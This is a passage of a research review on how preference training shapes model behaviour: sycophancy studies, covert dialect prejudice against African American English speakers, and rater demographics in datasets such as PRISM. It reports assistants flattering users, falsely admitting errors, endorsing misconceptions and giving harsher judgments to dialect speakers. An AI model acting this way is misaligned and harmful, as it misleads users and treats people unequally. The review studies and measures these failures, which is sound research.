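About eighteen months before the GPT-4o incident, Anthropic researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for the same problem (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often analyzed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's if the user had attributed it to her, even though they could name the real author when asked.

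The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to find out whether people's votes encouraged this. GPT-4 marked how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 qualities, and a regression estimated how much each quality helped an answer win. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of winning, but truthfulness also helped. No single quality changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

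Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

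These figures come from a deliberately difficult test, in which the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The results therefore show how well the scoring handles a very persuasive falsehood. This is a reasonable test because optimization searches for such answers.

Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic answer with an explained correction. They were not the people who held the misconception. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More votes from similar people would therefore help least on the questions where the reward model was weakest.

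### Optimization did not make everything worse

Sharma and colleagues optimized against this reward model in two ways. First, they sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the highest-scoring one. This made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about a poem. Second, they used the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. During that training, biased feedback and repeated mistakes about poems both became more common. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or demonstrations must have contributed.

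The reward model also selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. It had evidently learned something about which answers were truthful, though by default it gave this too little weight. But in one experiment, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and had it generate 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. When the ordinary reward model picked the best answer to each, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always picked a truthful answer when there was one.

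### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for when optimization makes a trait more common. They start from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In this report's notation, their theorem is

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, exp(reward / β)) / Z

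The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger exponential weights than the others. Z is the average weight. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential weight. If a share p of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / Z

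Suppose the wrong answer in the earlier 60–40 example is wrong because it agrees with the user. Its probability starts at 30%, and its reward is ln 1.5 if the correct answer's is zero. At β = 0.2, the wrong answer has a weight of 7.6 and the correct one has a weight of 1, so Z is 0.3 × 7.6 + 0.7 × 1, or 2.98. The wrong answer's probability rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.6 / 2.98, or about 46 points, to the same 76% as before.

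Real answers vary in quality, so a majority vote for agreement does not determine whether training makes agreement more or less common. Suppose every correction has a reward of zero. Four fifths of the agreeing answers are polished and beat a correction 75% of the time, while the rest are crude and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 60% of comparisons, but their average reward is slightly below zero because the crude ones almost always lose. Extremely weak optimization would make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 1, however, the polished answers have three times the weight of a correction, and agreement rises from 30% to 51%, with polished answers making up almost all of it.

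### A tilt on a third of prompts

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement, using prompts from tests that Sharma and colleagues had built. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score.

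This is a percentage of prompts, whereas the 60–40 split in the example describes votes on one pair of answers. On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the reward favored correction. When the researchers sampled more answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy fell on these prompts and rose on the others, as their theory predicts. A similar mixture could explain why optimization increased some forms of sycophancy in the Claude experiments and reduced others.

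The 30 to 40% figure is a rough estimate. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone or length as well as in agreement, which the researchers did not control for. Some prompts contained no real misconception; in one published example, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. The largest of the three reward models had about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much bigger ones, although the tilt toward agreement was about equally common in all three.

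### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, it subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees:

λ = β × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, λ is zero. In the 60–40 example, λ is 0.2 × ln 7.6, or 0.41. This cancels the raters' preference for the wrong answer, so that answer's share stays at 30%. Of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, the penalized one is the closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy already in the starting model.

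The proof treats agreement as all or nothing and assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. In practice, a developer also needs a detector for agreement, which is hard to recognize when a model endorses a belief only by what it leaves out. Optimization may exploit the detector's errors. The developer must also know which prompts contain false beliefs, and identifying them is much of what the raters found difficult.

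Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single value for all of them. They did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers when they used the adjusted reward to pick the best of several samples.

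### People trusted the flattering model more

The problem extends beyond questions with correct answers, because many people ask chatbots about their relationships and personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The study used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions.

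On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. One writer had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. Reddit's verdict was that visitors should take their trash home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The abstract reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. A chart in the paper shows how far each model is above the human rate of 39% on the advice questions, and the average gap is 48 points. In an earlier version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, a table lists rates of 39.1% for people and 77 to 94% for the models, with an average of about 87%. The relative increase from the human rate to that average would be about 123%. The published paper uses both 48 and 49 without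 explaining why they differ.

These rates leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which made up 57% to 86% of answers to the advice questions, depending on the model. Across all answers, GPT-5 explicitly approved of the user's action 39% of the time, GPT-4o 19% and people 12%. The smallest Mistral model explicitly approved slightly less often than people did. The study used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model already leaned toward approval before the April update.

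Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit post whose writer other users had blamed, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participants' actions as either justified or unjustified.

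In all three experiments, people who got approval felt more certain that they were in the right, by 1 to 2 points on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The effects were smallest in the live chats. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

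People also preferred the model that approved of them. After the live chats, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence and integrity more, and said they were more likely to use it again. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval affected their judgment just as much. These results help explain OpenAI's user trial, since people who had just received bad advice would have rated it highly.

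The experiments had no neutral condition. They compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in trust may reflect a dislike of being condemned. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so a participant who felt less need to apologize was not necessarily mistaken.

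### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. The researchers labeled the validity of the claim in each message in advance, and counted a failure only when a model went along with a claim it should have challenged or qualified. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models near the bottom. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the study doesn't cover later ones such as GPT-5.5. These rates are not comparable with the 51% for Reddit posts because the prompts and scoring differ.

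The models agreed inappropriately at an average rate of 34.2% when the user signaled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by about 7 points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had also reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta study used synthetic profiles, so its results show how sensitive the models are to such information, but not how often the models mislead real users.

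The study does not explain why some models did much better than others, but it identifies two things that reduce sycophancy. One is distance between the personal information and the question. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics between the profile and the message, the increase shrank from 7 points to 2.4. The study suggests that assistants could leave out the profile when a user needs a factual correction.

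The other is the wording of the instructions for AI judges, which many developers now use in place of some human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model against judges that used such criteria, for 20 values they had picked as likely to encourage agreement. After training, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the judge's instructions emphasized the value and 37.9% when they were neutral. Emphasizing the opposite value lowered the rate only to 36.9%.

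## Dialect prejudice: less open racism, persistent hidden bias

A well-informed rater can spot flattery or an invented fact in a single answer, but unequal treatment is harder to spot because it is a difference between the answers that different people get. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in how language models judge speakers of African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The most recent models they tested described Black people favorably when a prompt named their race, but associated AAE with laziness, low-status jobs and crime.

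### Judging a speaker by dialect

Sociolinguists have long used the matched guise test, in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. Any difference in their judgments should reflect their attitudes to the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test for language models and called their version matched-guise probing.

One tweet in their data begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". The version in Standardized American English (SAE) has "I am" instead of "I be" and ends "because they feel too real". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to each adjective on a list. Neither prompt mentions race. Each adjective then gets a score:

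association score = average of ln(probability after the AAE text / probability after the SAE text)

A positive score means the model links the adjective more with AAE than with SAE. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the SAE version, that pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69. Probabilities of 20% and 10% would contribute the same amount, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would call anyone lazy.

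The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. They also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because the posts of two real job applicants would differ in content as well as dialect.

### Adjectives, jobs and sentences

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which American students chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The students also chose some positive words, such as "musical" and "religious", but the models' top five had none. Rated for favorability, the models' associations with AAE were more negative than any human stereotypes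 of African Americans recorded in the Princeton studies or a 2012 follow-up.

The researchers then replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's top adjectives for Black people were all positive, including "brilliant", while their top adjectives for speakers of AAE were all negative.

The models linked AAE least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard and singer. The strength of the link with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

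In a hypothetical trial, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used SAE. In a second test, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models sentenced 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers to death rather than life in prison.

### Comparing models with and without human feedback

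To see what human feedback changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

| Favorability of the top five adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the race | 0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |

Open bias fell and hidden bias stayed about the same, so the gap between them grew. The 1933 stereotypes were slightly stronger in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The test therefore does not establish the claim, made in Hofmann and colleagues' discussion, that models trained with human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice. The evidence for an effect of model size is better, since larger models showed more hidden bias and less open bias, even though they were better at processing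 AAE.

These two models differ in more than human feedback, so Hofmann and colleagues go too far in saying that comparing them isolates the effect of that feedback. OpenAI built this version of GPT-3.5 on a newer base model that had learned from code as well as text, and also trained the model on demonstrations. Either change could have hidden an effect of the ratings or produced a similar one.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, testing word associations instead of dialect in two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining. When asked whether they agreed that black goes with "revolver" and white with "wallet", the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.1%. When asked to pair the words, the base model made biased pairings 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%, compared with 50% for random pairing.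 Some of this increase may come from better instruction-following, because a base model may answer such questions haphazardly. Meta's training after pretraining also combined demonstrations with preference ratings, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

### Three training methods on one model

The most direct test is to measure a base model's bias before and after preference training. Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning to What?* with Llama 3 8B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, using three methods: direct preference optimization (DPO), ORPO and RLOO. DPO and ORPO both learn directly from comparisons, but ORPO does so without measuring change from a starting model. RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the reward for each sampled answer with the average for the others. The researchers concluded that, in most cases,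 training "either worsened both covert and overt biases or left them relatively unchanged".

In an expanded version of the paper, Barnhart and colleagues (2025) give the association scores behind this conclusion. The last column below is the score for unfavorable traits minus the score for favorable ones, so a larger number means a stronger slant against speakers of AAE.

| Model | Unfavorable traits | Favorable traits | Difference |
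|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| After DPO | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| After ORPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| After RLOO | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta's own training) | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

The base model linked both very good and very bad traits with AAE, and neutral ones slightly with SAE. All three methods kept this pattern and increased the slant toward bad traits, though RLOO barely increased it. DPO also widened the gap between low-prestige and high-prestige jobs from 0.10 to 0.43, while the other two methods hardly changed it.

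The results for open bias were mixed. When the prompts named a race, the same difference in trait scores rose from 0.18 to 0.24 after DPO, fell to 0.14 after RLOO and reversed to −0.14 after ORPO. These figures are noisy because they rest on only eight racial terms, such as "Black" and "Caucasian".

The training was also weak. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and mostly went through the data once. They scored 1,000 answers from each model with two reward models. ORPO and RLOO hardly raised the average score from one reward model and lowered it from the other. DPO achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that Meta's own training did. Because the training barely achieved its main purpose, it gives little evidence of what stronger training could do to bias. Meta's Instruct model provides some evidence. It had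 far more training and lower association scores, but its slant of 0.18 was no smaller than the base model's.

Most of the experiments also omitted the training on demonstrations that normally comes before DPO. When the researchers included it, DPO changed the model's associations much less. They acknowledge that their preference data were not designed to remove hidden bias. They had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the conversations into AAE and trained on those instead, but the overall pattern remained.

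### Why ratings miss unequal treatment

We would expect this pattern from the way people rate answers. A rater can mark down a slur, and such ratings may have helped InstructGPT produce less toxic text when told to be polite. But a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, and discrimination shows up only when answers to different prompts are compared. Suggesting that an applicant become a cook may be sensible. It is unfair if the model would have suggested a professorship for the same application written in SAE, but the rater never sees that second answer.

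Suppose a model favors "cook" over "professor" by 4 to 1 when an applicant writes in AAE and by 2 to 1 when the applicant writes in SAE. Raters prefer "professor" by 60 to 40 in both cases. The formula for a trained model's probabilities implies that training at β = 1 divides both odds by 1.5, giving about 2.7 to 1 and 1.3 to 1. The odds of "cook" over "professor" are still twice as high for the applicant who writes in AAE. Stronger optimization would make "professor" more likely for both applicants without changing that ratio.

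Reading more answers one by one wouldn't help a rater much either. An 80% chance of detecting the gap between conviction rates of 68.7% and 62.1% requires about 800 separate decisions for each dialect and a record of which dialect each defendant used.

Ratings can also make the disparity worse if the reward depends on dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 public reward models on prompts and answers that software had translated into AAE. On the translated text, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average than on the original, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, and a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. The ranking reversed when the translation dropped the word "is" from the question.

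All 17 reward models also scored the SAE versions of answers higher, even when the prompt was in AAE. The results were mixed on tweets that people had written and translated, with slightly more reward models favoring AAE than SAE. Mire and colleagues suggest that the lack of AAE in preference data partly explains the drop in accuracy. Raters who don't speak AAE may also mistake it for rudeness.

Hofmann and colleagues offer a related explanation. People know about open racism, so developers filter it out of training text and raters give it low ratings. Far fewer people know about dialect prejudice, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally.

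### Tweets, translations and hypothetical trials

Matched-guise probing requires that the two versions of a text differ only in dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that the paired tweets differ in other ways too. The crowdworkers who translated the tweets into SAE had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the text more formal. They also removed swear words, against their instructions. In more than 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contains more swearing than its translation. A model might judge a speaker harshly for the swearing alone, so Harvey and colleagues recommend against using these pairs for matched-guise probing.

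Hofmann and colleagues have a partial answer. They tested eight features of AAE separately, including "finna" for the near future and "ain't" as a general negative, and each evoked the stereotypes. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general dislike of nonstandard writing cannot fully explain the effect. The unrelated, untranslated tweets gave broadly similar results, though they also differ in topic. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

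The trials are unrealistic, as no court would decide a case on a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues left out other evidence to measure the effect of dialect alone. Their percentages therefore show that dialect can affect a judgment, but not how often it would change a real verdict.

The researchers inferred each verdict from the probabilities of two words, such as "life" and "death", rather than having the models write one. They corrected these probabilities for how likely each word was when the prompt contained no tweet, so that a model's general tendency to favor one word would not decide every case. If the correction is a simple division, a model could give "life" a probability of 3% with a tweet and 6% without one, and "death" 1% with a tweet and 1.5% without one. The corrected values would be 0.5 and 0.67, so this would count as a death sentence even though the model was three times as likely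 to write "life". Asking for written verdicts would have required the researchers to bypass some models' safeguards.

Harvey and colleagues recommend testing finished products on the tasks people use them for. They asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, questions written in several English dialects, and it gave worse answers to questions in the less prestigious dialects, especially when they also contained typos. This kind of test is more realistic, but poor answers may come from a failure to understand a dialect as well as from prejudice against its speakers.

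### Replications on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, between January and March 2026. It used yes-or-no questions about matched texts in AAE and standard English, which avoids having to interpret word probabilities. All 19 models were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in AAE, by 31 percentage points on average, and 16 were less likely to call the writer intelligent. The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone, but that question is close to asking whether the text is in standard English. The judgments about the writer are therefore better evidence of prejudice, though they are based on only 15 pairs of short introductions, which Törnberg constructed from a list of dialect features.

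When Törnberg changed only the names in otherwise identical biographies, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers trained models not to discriminate by name, because auditors can easily notice when "Lakisha" scores lower than "Emily", and that they overcorrected. If so, developers who know to run paired tests can change a disparity that no single rating shows. The correction seems to have been narrow, since most models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

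Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the paired tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticize. They asked three models to score each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was usually larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it scored them separately, even though the two tweets mean the same thing. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. A company that uses a model to rank applicants against one another could therefore get more biased results than one that has it score each applicant alone.

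Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the side-by-side bias further. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' results, but Hofmann and colleagues named a race, not a dialect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, likewise found that models were more biased when a prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. Training may have taught models to avoid showing bias when a prompt uses words such as "Black", but not when it identifies a group in other ways.

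### Attempts to reduce hidden bias

Ratings of single answers don't show whether a model treats dialects equally, so one remedy is to train on pairs of texts that differ in dialect. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the AAE versions of tweets the same scores it had given the SAE versions. The bias shrank on about half the traits when the model scored tweets separately, but it grew on others, and the results were less consistent when the model compared tweets side by side. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section lists both among those that got worse.

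Sun and colleagues instead made a model more aware of race. They found that aligned Llama 3 models tended to represent "black" and "white" as colors when the context was ambiguous, which may have prevented the models' learned caution about race from taking effect. They replaced the model's internal activity for those two words with activity from a prompt that was clearly about race. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, still far above the 50% expected by chance. Nobody has shown that this method also reduces dialect bias.

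*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies a similar technique, activation steering, to dialect. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Adding a "dialect direction" to the models' internal activity shifted this preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did. The test measures which dialect a model prefers to continue in, so it doesn't show whether steering would also change how the model judges speakers. Developers would also need to ask AAE speakers what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

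## PRISM: how raters' backgrounds and habits enter the data

Most preference datasets record which answer won a comparison but little about the person who chose it, so a developer can't check whether speakers of African American English, or people in Nigeria, would have chosen differently. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Researchers have used it to study how raters differ, how consistent they are, and whether training a model on one person's ratings serves that person better.

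### Who took part

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Two groups of 300 roughly matched the US and UK populations by age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered other countries. The full sample still leaned White, Western and educated.

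Participants first answered a survey about themselves and about how an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100, and then continued talking with the top-rated model. The researchers told the models to limit answers to 50 words, so that length would influence the ratings less.

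InstructGPT's raters had detailed rules about what to reward, but PRISM's researchers gave participants none because they wanted the participants' own opinions. In Coyne's terms, those opinions are evidence about a community. In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, helpfulness and good writing were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and answers were spread widely on both sides.

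### How the ranking changed with the raters

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one's answers beat the others'. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 stood four places lower among American participants, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

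Some of this movement is due to chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models varied considerably, so a model's seven-place rise in Africa is weak evidence about African tastes. People from different places also ask about different things, which could change a model's rank even if everyone judged answers alike. But participants who asked matching questions still preferred different answers. One such question was whether God exists, which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked.

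PRISM also tested what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. Each group, drawn from the representative US sample, picked the model it rated highest, and the study measured how well that model suited other people. Larger groups generally chose better. Groups of 100 men chose worse for the whole population than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white participants did slightly better than mixed groups by that measure, but their choices left non-white people worse off, which the overall average hid.

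No model would have been most people's favorite. The most popular model had a 45% chance of being an American participant's favorite when shown with three others, compared with 25% for a model picked at random.

### One reward model for two groups

Ordinary RLHF also makes one choice for everybody, because it gives each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students in the United States can get federal aid called a Pell Grant, but most of the chatbot's users come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

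Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, and 20% prefer one that mentions it. The reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model starts out mentioning the grant half the time, training at β = 0.2 multiplies the odds against mentioning it by 4⁵, or 1,024. The model would then mention it in about one answer in a thousand.

Now suppose that leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to each richer student, and mentioning it is worth 10 points to each poorer one. Averaged over all students, mentioning it is worth 2 points and leaving it out is worth only 0.8. The votes don't record how strongly each student prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the raters' income "hidden context" because it affects the ratings but isn't given to the reward model. If students stated their family's income in the prompt, a reward model could learn to score answers differently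 for richer and poorer students.

When there are three or more possible answers, the reward model's ranking may not match the majority's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often, the standard Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others.

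Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Share of raters who prefer it to each rival | Average share | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% over Y, 60% over Z | 60% | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% over X, 100% over Z | 70% | 1.55 |
| Z | 40% over X, 0% over Y | 20% | 0 |

Y gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer X to both alternatives. The fitted scores predict that 58% of raters would choose Y over X, but only 40% would. If the model had never written Z, X would have gotten the highest reward.

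Y is a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank X last. But the developers may not know they have adopted this rule, and raters could exploit it. If everyone in the X group falsely ranked Z above Y, Y's average would drop to 40% and X would get the highest reward.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because income matters much more for one answer than for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefits from comparisons alone. They don't treat the average as an ideal, though, because it can give a few people with extreme preferences too much influence.

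### American opinions before and after feedback

The theory predicts that a trained model will reflect its raters' shared leanings, but finished models also reflect their pretraining text, their demonstrations and the company's rules. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. It scored how closely the probabilities a model gave to each question's options matched the shares of people who had chosen them, with 1 for a perfect match.

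| Group | OpenAI's davinci (base model) | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (after feedback training) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model matched conservatives and liberals about equally. The later model matched every group less well, and the match with conservatives fell most. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift toward liberal, wealthier and better-educated people.

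The match is poorer partly because the later model's answers are less varied. It often gave one option a probability above 99%, and its implied approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99%, which no large group of Americans would match. Strong optimization can turn a mild leaning into near-certainty, as in the earlier 60–40 example.

Santurkar and colleagues caution against attributing the direction of the shift to the raters, because OpenAI did not publish the data behind its commercial models or identify the raters. The groups that text-davinci-003 matched best do resemble the young, educated contractors who worked on InstructGPT. But text-davinci-003 differed from davinci in more than feedback training, since OpenAI also built it on a newer base model. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, so such training does not always produce this shift. All nine models, including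 the base models, matched people over 65 poorly, so a shortage of older raters cannot fully explain that gap.

### Dialects and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, came closer to separating the causes by testing open models at each stage of training. In one test, models guessed the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. The base models were right about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. Training Mistral 7B on demonstrations raised its accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Preference training had much smaller effects, so the demonstrations created most of the gap between dialects.

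Ryan and colleagues compared Llama 2's answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, while the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Between the two versions, the gap in agreement favoring Americans over Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and the gap favoring Americans over Chinese respondents grew from 1.4 to 3.1. Agreement with Americans relative to Germans and Australians did not change significantly.

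The other three chat models moved in similar directions, but their preference data came from GPT-4, not from people. The nationality of human raters could have affected those models only indirectly, through GPT-4's training. Another possible cause is that the demonstrations they were trained on were mostly in English.

A reward model may also fail to pass its slant on to the chatbot it trains. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind a chatbot called Starling to score answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But the chatbot trained with this reward model still ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues think this is because such questions rarely came up in training.

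These comparisons show that pretraining and demonstrations matter a great deal, but they don't measure how much the raters contribute. Company instructions make that harder to measure, because a vote may reflect a rule rather than the rater's own view. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on ratings from different countries, with all raters given the same prompts and instructions. PRISM has the rater profiles needed for this.

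### The dispute over "delve"

Readers noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" and some other words far more often than people do. One popular explanation is that companies hire many raters in the Global South, where these words may be more common in formal English, and the model learned the raters' vocabulary.

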